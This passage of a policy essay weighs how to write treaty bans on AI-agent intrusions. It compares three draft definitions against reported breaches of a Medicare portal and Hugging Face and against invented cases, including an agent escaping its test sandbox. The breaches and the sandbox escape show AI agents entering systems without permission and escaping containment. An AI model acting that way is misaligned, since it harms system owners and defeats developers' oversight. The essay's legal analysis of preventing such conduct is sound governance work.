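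The argument is strongest for a disaster that would leave nobody able to apply its lessons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban the development of AI far more capable than any human. Nobody knows which step would produce such a system, so Article I also bans activities that "materially advance toward" it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes strict oversight of any development that uses more than a set amount of computing power. A numerical threshold is clear without an incident to define it, but it can go out of date as developers learn to do more with less computing power. Experts raised this problem at a December 2025 meeting in London, summarised in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026).

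Supporters of red lines often point to older treaties. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, and the Global Call's website cites all three as evidence that agreement is possible. But armies had used poison gas and landmines for decades before governments agreed to the present bans. The website also cites a closer precedent, the 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning, which governments adopted before anyone was known to have cloned a person. That precedent offers little encouragement, because the declaration is not binding and 34 states voted against it.

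Early discussion doesn't guarantee an early rule either. In an interview with Mark Leon Goldberg for *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation said the UN began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013, thirteen years before governments agreed to draft an instrument.

Drafters who work without cases can also aim at the wrong thing. The Global Call itself contains no specific red lines, but its website offers examples, without endorsing them. The one on cyberattacks would prohibit the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". At minimum, this covers

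- mass attacks that let novices trick people into giving up their passwords,
- fully autonomous attacks on well-defended critical infrastructure, and
- finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

The campaign seems to have written this before the summer of 2026, and it probably would not cover the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had not released the agent and a statistics portal is hardly well-defended critical infrastructure. The experts in London came closer when they discussed strict limits on AI models' access to sensitive government data. But they were mainly worried about access that an organisation grants to a model, and nobody had granted the Medicare agent access to the files it took.

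Still, a flawed text may be better than none, because in the urn model a first incident has the most influence when there is little earlier material. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares national laws with the six risk areas that the Global Call's workshops converged on, including loss of control and offensive cyber capabilities. It finds that negotiators would have little existing practice to draw on in the areas where the harm could be most serious.

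### The case for waiting

Those who would wait can point to existing rules. An essay on Just Security argues that most international rules are flexible enough to cover new technology through "evolutionary interpretation". For example, the ICJ has held that the ban on force applies to every kind of weapon. Several of the experts in London favoured a similar approach to AI that helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They preferred to ask courts to apply existing treaties to AI, because they thought a new treaty might be weaker.

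This depends on a case reaching a court and the loser accepting the result. Browne (2026), in *China’s maritime playbook for AI*, recalls that China called a ruling against its claims in the South China Sea "nothing but a scrap of paper".

Harold Koh set out the American view of force in cyberspace in 2012. In September 2026, he and Beatrice Walton argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. On this view, lawyers need not wait for a court case or a disaster.

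Koh also belongs to the Oxford Process, a group of lawyers whose method falls between codifying and waiting. Since it began during the COVID-19 pandemic, the group has issued several statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations, for example against health care and elections. More than 100 specialists signed each one, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, and the group plans to address AI too. Lawyers can write such a statement quickly and revise it after the next incident, but as with the Tallinn Manuals, no government has to accept it.

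The intrusions of 2026 have so far produced more political support than legal wording. The leaders who backed the Finnish and Norwegian call in September pointed out that AI systems had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They suggested a UN institution to bring governments together when a model crosses "defined capability thresholds", but according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they did not define any. In November seven AI companies signed a text in Paris on evaluations and incident reporting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

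Some supporters now want red lines by a later date. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil establish them around a summit in Geneva in June 2027, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Only AI companies that met agreed safety requirements could enter these countries' combined markets.

Drafters can codify red lines early and still learn from cases. The Future Society, which helped to launch the Global Call, also argues that incidents can reveal where new red lines are needed, because nobody can foresee every harm. The practical problem is to write a rule now that can be improved in light of later incidents.

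### One ban in three versions

Suppose states agree to prohibit break-ins by AI agents and to take reasonable steps to prevent them. They would have at least three ways to define a break-in.

- Version A copies the Medicare facts: "An AI agent under test must not enter a foreign government's computer system without permission and take non-public data."
- Version B depends on harm: "An AI agent must not enter a computer system without permission if this causes death, serious injury, or serious damage to property or essential services."
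- Version C depends on authorisation: "An AI agent must not get past a control that restricts access to a computer system unless someone entitled to grant access has agreed. This includes an agent that takes files from a government portal during research, one that breaks into a company's servers during a test, and one that breaks in on a user's orders."

Two real and three invented events can test these definitions:

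1. the Medicare breach,
2. the Hugging Face breach,
3. a criminal orders an agent to copy an insurance company's customer records, and nobody is hurt,
4. an agent with a routine office task enters a private hospital's network and disables it, and two patients die, and
5. during a test, an agent escapes from its isolated environment into another of the developer's own servers, where a monitor stops it.

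A good definition should cover the first four events, because in each an agent enters someone else's system without permission. It should leave out the fifth, because developers run tests to find such failures. In the table, a "hit" is an event the definition rightly covers, a "miss" is one it should cover but doesn't, and a "false alarm" is one it covers but should leave out.

The table also includes the EU's "serious incident" and California's "critical safety incident". Legislators wrote these definitions to decide what companies must report, not what agents may do. The table doesn't account for limits on where each law applies or which companies must report.

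| Event | Version A | Version B | Version C | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Medicare | Hit | Miss | Hit | Probably a miss | Miss |
| 2. Hugging Face | Miss | Probably a miss | Hit | Depends on whether it breached privacy or did serious damage | Miss, unless the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe |
| 3. Insurer | Miss | Miss | Hit | Probably a hit | Miss |
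| 4. Hospital | Miss | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit, if the developer lost control of a frontier model |
| 5. Contained test | Rightly left out | Rightly left out | False alarm | Rightly left out | Rightly left out |

Version A follows the original breach so closely that an agent could do the same thing to a company, or after its release to the public, without breaking the rule.

Version B covers the worst event, and governments might find it the easiest to sign because it would rarely apply. But two identical break-ins could fall on different sides of the line by luck. If the hospital had had a backup system, the patients might have lived and the agent might not have crossed the line. The EU's definition covers the insurer's case only through data protection law.

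Version C produces a false alarm because the agent entered the developer's second server without the developer's authorisation. Drafters can correct this by limiting the rule to systems that belong to someone other than the developer. They might not notice the problem if they considered only the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches, in which the agents reached outsiders' systems.

The comparison favours version C because both use lack of permission as the test for a violation. A government that wants red lines only for grave harm would call the Medicare breach a false alarm and prefer version B. Versions B and C can be combined in a rule that is broken by acting without authorisation and carries a penalty based on the harm done.

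If a user gives an AI agent her password for a website whose terms forbid such agents, it is unclear whether she or the website is entitled to authorise access. Older computer crime laws raise similar questions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for his work. The US Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law concerned which files he could reach, not why he opened them. Drafters could borrow from such decisions. The American law firm Buchalter (2026) likewise suggests that an existing legal theory may apply to agents that break out of tests, since legislation is slow.

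### Ways to loosen a first case's hold

Version C uses a non-exhaustive list, because the word "includes" makes its three cases examples. The 1998 Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court similarly names ten kinds of crime against humanity, such as murder and torture, and then adds "other inhumane acts of a similar character". In 2021 the court used that phrase to convict Dominic Ongwen, a Ugandan rebel commander, of forced marriage, which the list does not mention. Such wording creates uncertainty, and a defendant can fairly complain that he could not tell in advance what the law forbade. Judges also have to compare new acts with the listed ones, so the first cases keep some influence. Drafters can help by choosing examples that have little in common except the feature that matters.

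Drafters can also put examples in an annex that is easier to amend than the main text. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, and its annex lists particular chemicals for declaration and inspection. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, governments added Novichok agents to the annex, effective June 2020. The general ban already covered the use of Novichoks as weapons before they were listed. However, officials and companies may plan around the list and neglect the general rule, and each update can start a new dispute.

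*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a larger version of this structure, with a general treaty and separate protocols on urgent subjects. Protocols can cover more than an annex can, but a state can usually decline to join the ones it dislikes.

Under tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. The 1974 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea uses this procedure for most of its technical rules. An amendment fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties together have at least half of the world's merchant shipping. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, governments used the procedure to bring in security rules for ships and ports, adopted in December 2002 and in force from July 2004. The drawback is that a state can acquire new duties by doing nothing, possibly without a vote in its parliament.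 Governments would probably accept this procedure for amending the examples under version C but not its general rule.

A treaty can require its parties to review it on a schedule, whether or not there has been another disaster. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer requires an assessment of its controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. It originally required states to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out. Reviews can also fail, as when the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's five-yearly conferences ended without an agreed document in 2015 and 2022. Frequent reviews also leave companies unsure how long today's rules will last. For AI, even four years may be too long, since agents went from laboratory tests to real intrusions in less time.

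People are more willing to explain an accident if the explanation won't be used to punish them. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. A similar inquiry into the Medicare breach could have established what instructions the agent had without first deciding whether OpenAI broke the law. However, if investigators keep testimony confidential, victims may have to prove the same facts again in court. Such an inquiry also fails if the investigator has something to hide. Iran led the inquiry into its own shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, and Ukraine rejected the report.

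Finally, a treaty can require states to publish their legal positions after an incident. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report it to the Security Council immediately. These reports give lawyers a record of what governments claim, although many are brief and only the state that used force has to write one. An AI treaty could instead require the victim's government, and the government of the country where the developer is based, to state within a few months whether they think anyone broke the rule. Neither government could then stay vague, and Australia, for example, might have had to accuse its closest ally. Asking every party to the treaty for its view would make this less awkward, but many governments would probably send a sentence or nothing at all.
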